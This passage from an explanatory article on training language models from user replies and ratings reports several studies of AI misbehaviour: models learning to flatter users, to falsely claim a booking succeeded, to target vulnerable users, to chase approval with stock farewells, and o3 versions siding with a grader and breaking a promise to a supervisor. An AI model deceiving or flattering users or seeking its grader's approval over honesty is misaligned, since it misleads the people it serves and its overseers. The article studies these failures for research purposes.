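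This fits the idea that a model has to understand a response before it can correct itself. An error message such as "KeyError: 'revenue'" doesn't include a fix, but a model that has learned which commands produce the error can work out that the column has another name. But improving the copy doesn't always improve the model itself. At a prediction weight of 0.1, the copy solved 49.1 per cent of the tasks, while the model solved only 36.5 per cent.

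Guo and colleagues also conclude that distillation improves prediction, because accuracy rose from 37 to 73 per cent when they added it. A simpler explanation may be that distillation helps mainly by keeping the model's behaviour sensible, much as the reward does in ECHO. The model learns to predict responses to its own actions, and without distillation those actions got worse. On AppWorld, a set of multi-app tasks, prediction alone reduced the success rate from 16.7 to 5.5 per cent. A model that acts this badly collects many similar errors and few useful examples.

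The prediction and distillation losses don't have to train on the same attempts. The model solved 38.6 per cent of the shop tasks when they used the same attempts and still solved 36.6 per cent when they used different ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is uncertain. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning how the environment responds in general.

For the same model, GRPO solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. SELF also used less graphics-processor time across the main experiments, 16.4 hours against 41.2 for GRPO. However, counting the best of four attempts may favour a method that produces varied answers, and an assistant usually gets only one attempt with a customer.

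### Reading a reward from the teacher's tone

Before language models could follow hints well, Sumers, Ho and colleagues treated a teacher's words as evidence of what the teacher values (*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, 2020).

Researchers paired 208 crowd workers for a game in which one player steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player knows what each shape is worth and comments after every round. Praise or criticism appeared in 63 per cent of rounds and descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34 per cent. Only 6 per cent contained instructions, such as "Top left would have been better". Some rounds contained more than one kind of comment.

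Their program gives each comment a sentiment score $\zeta$, positive or negative, and works out what it refers to. "Good job" refers to all the shapes the robot has just collected, while "Yellow is bad" refers only to yellow ones. It then looks for values $w$ that explain the scores:

$$\zeta\approx f^\top w,$$

where $f$ lists the colours and shapes that the comment concerns. If "Yellow is bad" has a sentiment score of −16, for instance, the estimated value of yellow falls. The robot then chooses the shapes with the highest estimated total.

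In a second experiment, 148 people taught one of three programs. The basic version earned 34.7 per cent of the maximum score on average. A version that treated "pink circles" as praise and assumed that features the teacher didn't mention were less valuable earned 42.8 per cent. A small neural network trained to infer the values from words and actions earned 35.0 per cent. Human learners had earned 44.3 per cent, but they could see their score after each round.

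These teachers were people, unlike the simulated users of OpenClaw-RL, but they commented on only three colours and three shapes. The judge in OpenClaw-RL does a similar job without a list of such features, although it scores each turn as a whole and doesn't estimate what the user values.

### What each use requires

The best use of a reply depends on what it contains:

| Reply | Predicting it | Distilling from it | Turning it into a score |
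|---|---|---|---|
| "You should have checked the file first" | teaches the model when to expect this complaint | makes checking the file more likely | penalises the whole answer |
| "No, that's incorrect" | can help the model tell right answers from wrong ones | makes the given answer less likely | penalises the whole answer |
| "User not found" | teaches the model what a failed search returns | helps only if the model can infer the cause | penalises the whole action |
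| A request on a new subject | trains the model mostly to guess the subject | changes almost nothing | may count as approval |

Prediction has the fewest requirements. The reply only has to depend on the learner's answer, and the learner doesn't need to understand the reply beforehand, so Weston's untrained network could learn from it. Distillation would not have helped that network at first, because adding "No, the answer is kitchen" to its input would not have made it more likely to answer "kitchen".

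Distillation is more direct for a model that can follow a hint, but the reply has to contain a correction or allow the model to work one out. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives an example of a reply that does neither. An assistant makes up a customer's details and searches for the account, and the tool returns only "user not found". The paper's method summarises what happens later in the conversation and uses the summary as a hint for the earlier turn.

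A hint can also reveal too much. When Guo and colleagues gave the hinted copy in SDPO the correct solution and told it whether the attempt had succeeded, the trained Qwen3-4B solved 22.5 per cent of the shop tasks instead of 30.4. They don't explain the drop, but one likely reason is that the copy recommends actions that make sense only if the solution is already known. In the file example, the hint "the date should be 4 May" would train the model to write that date without looking it up. Wang and colleagues forbid the judge to reveal a tool's output in a hint, so that the model has to learn how to find the answer.

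## What does the learner pick up from a teacher who errs or is easily pleased?

Weston's script and Li's crowd workers had the right answers. Ordinary users often don't, and some are sure of a wrong one.

Suppose a teacher believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and rewards agreement, while the learner answers "Canberra" nine times out of ten:

| Learner's answer | Teacher's reply | Reward |
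|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | "No, it's Sydney" | −1 |
| "Sydney" | "Yes, it's Sydney" | +1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner says "Sydney", here 0.1. If the learner uses one distribution both to predict the teacher's answer and to choose its own, the formulas from the earlier toy example apply, with the wrong city in place of the right reply. The imitation gradient on the score for "Sydney" is $1-p=0.9$, and the reward gradient is $2p(1-p)=0.18$. Both losses make the error more likely, but imitation causes most of the early shift because this learner usually answers correctly at first.

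A language model can keep the teacher's role separate from its own to some extent, because markers show whose turn it is. It can learn that this teacher will say "Sydney" and still say "Canberra" in its own turn. The reward doesn't allow this separation, because it acts on the learner's own answer. Weston's forward prediction doesn't allow it either, because it trains the same probabilities that the learner uses to answer.

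When the same teacher gives both the words and the reward, the reward can't expose errors in the words, because both come from the same belief. If the teacher is wrong about one fact in ten, the words and the reward will be wrong about the same facts. If a second person gave the rewards, with the same error rate but independent mistakes, exactly one of the two people would be wrong on 18 per cent of the facts and both would be wrong on 1 per cent, so most errors would show up as a conflict.

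An answer key is better still. If a program rewards "Canberra" while the teacher goes on saying "Sydney", the total gradient on the score for "Sydney" is

$$(1-p)(\lambda-2p),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the imitation loss. The learner settles at $p=\lambda/2$, so it gives the wrong answer half of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 10 per cent of the time at $\lambda=0.2$. Song and colleagues used a weight of 0.2, and their puzzles and mathematics problems had this safeguard.

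Reward training can filter out mistakes that only a minority of teachers make, whereas imitation reproduces them. Suppose that three quarters of the teachers say and reward "Canberra", and the rest say and reward "Sydney". A learner that predicts them well gives "Sydney" a 25 per cent probability. But "Canberra" has an expected reward of +0.5 and "Sydney" one of −0.5, so training on reward alone pushes the learner towards always saying "Canberra". Neither loss can correct an error that most teachers share.

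### Thanks for a failed task

A teacher can also approve of a failure out of politeness, or because they can't see the result. Both happened in Kongsilp's experiments with simulated users.

In the online shop, one session ended without a purchase, and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me". The separate model that scored users' reactions gave this one the maximum. Three of five runs learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. Their test scores fell from about 13 out of 100 before training to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

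Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has judged the result at all. On recorded reactions, it classified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, down from 15.8 per cent. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent instead of 70.

Interpreting a user's words more accurately doesn't help if the user can't see what happened. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, a simulated customer talks to the model but doesn't see the database that records the bookings. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from 232 conversations that ended in apparent approval, but only 47 of them had succeeded. The reader had understood the customers correctly, because they were sincerely grateful. After 30 days, the model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25 to 2 per cent. Models that trained only on real successes ended at 35 per cent, though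 each figure is an average of only three runs.

On the airline tasks, customers even approved more often when the agent failed. Before any training, they clearly approved after 30 per cent of the failed conversations and 6 per cent of the successful ones. This is probably partly because some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and few customers thank it for refusing. Kongsilp didn't train the models to predict the customers' words, but doing so would have taught them to expect thanks more often after a failure than after a success.

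### From simulated users to ChatGPT

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such answers, it learned to recognise those users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else.

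The remedies worked only partly. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often did not change after the harmful training.

These users were language models instructed to react in exploitable ways, so the experiment couldn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

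OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

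The update had done well in automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

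A study at Meta isolates the effect of approval better, because it changed only the weight on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts that users attach to about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on the new score raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent.

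Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The model also began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so a farewell was an easy way to earn one. The reward model also penalized justified refusals.

Han and colleagues' reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts, but this accuracy doesn't help if users reward the wrong thing.

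Written replies have similar problems. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests. *WildReward* found that users also complain about correct refusals. A learner trained to predict these replies comes to expect them, but one that treats them as rewards becomes more willing to give harmful answers.

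Finding the feedback is also hard. In Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

### Doing what the grader wants

A model can learn to flatter simply because flattery earned rewards. It might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

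They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while the other copy's said the reverse. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so any difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows.

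On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, both against users and against the leadership. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less during the run when the documents set users against the leadership, so the trend isn't just a sign that later versions absorb documents better.

Another experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

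| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before training on any documents as it did after training on those about a task-focused grader. Those documents therefore didn't teach it to break the promise, but the ones about an honest grader largely stopped it. Its honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

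In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the o3 run used reward and the later training on documents used next-word prediction, so the two were not combined in a joint objective. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a grader's preferences by predicting text and then act on them. A joint learner gets similar information from its teacher's replies. Predicting those replies could help it seek approval more effectively, or it could teach the learner what the teacher is trying to correct. Nobody has yet compared o3, or a similar model, trained with and without such a prediction loss.

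El and Zou (2025) ran the closest test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience read two messages at a time, commented on them and chose one. One method trained the model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred, which is a modern form of RBI. The other also trained it to predict the comments, with $\lambda=1$, so it combines approval with prediction, though without a policy gradient.

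The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem after training, first for approval alone and then with prediction added:

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 1.43 → 1.27 | 2.41 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 30.01 → 29.87 | 24.45 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 6.97 → 7.23 | 6.41 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.69 → 1.86 | 1.24 → 1.37 |
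| Disinformation on social media | 3.97 → 4.79 | 6.64 → 5.53 |

Compared with the untrained models, both methods increased every problem except Llama's disinformation on social media. Adding prediction raised six of the ten figures and lowered three, and the average change was less than 0.1 percentage points. The two largest changes, an increase and a decrease of about ten messages in a thousand, were both in social media disinformation. These results give no sign that prediction protects a model from an easily pleased audience or makes the problems much worse.

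The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so it could say what was appealing but not what was false. Comments from people who know the product would be a fairer test of prediction.

### When the teacher's words reveal the error

A teacher's written reply can reveal a mistake that a reward alone would not. A reward of +1 for "Sydney" gives no reason, but "Yes, the biggest city is always the capital" contains a claim that somebody can check. The imitation loss trains the model on this sentence as it would on any other, so to catch the mistake, either a person has to review the replies or the model has to weigh them against what it already knows.

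A learner that can predict a well-informed critic can find its own mistakes before anyone else sees them. The assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained writes a draft, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if fixed rules classify the predicted reply as dissatisfied. During training, the simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, so the assistant can learn which objections they would have drawn.

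Reward alone taught the assistant little about its user. The table shows how closely its predictions matched the words of the user's actual replies, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.0 | 19.7 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Writing | 15.8 | 35.8 |

The prediction loss also made the hidden revisions more useful in mathematics. When the assistant's first program failed a test, its final score averaged 46.2 with this loss and 40.5 without it.

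Zeng's simulated user was a reliable critic because it had reference information about each task. With a worse teacher, the same self-check would reproduce the teacher's faults. An assistant that had learned to predict the Sydney teacher would expect an objection to "Canberra" and change its correct answer. One that had learned from Kongsilp's grateful customers would expect thanks and leave a failed booking unfixed.

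Models also tend to accept criticism too easily. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a model that its answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its correct answers but corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. The criticism reduced accuracy most after the model had been trained on preferences between answers.

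If a model abandons 30 per cent of its right answers when criticised and corrects 6 per cent of its wrong ones, and it is right half of the time, it gains from such criticism only if the critic objects to wrong answers more than five times as often as to right ones. The same applies to objections that a model predicts or writes itself. But the messages behind these rates said only that the answer was wrong. A critique that points to a specific mistake, like many of those in Song's experiment, gives the model something to check before it changes its answer.
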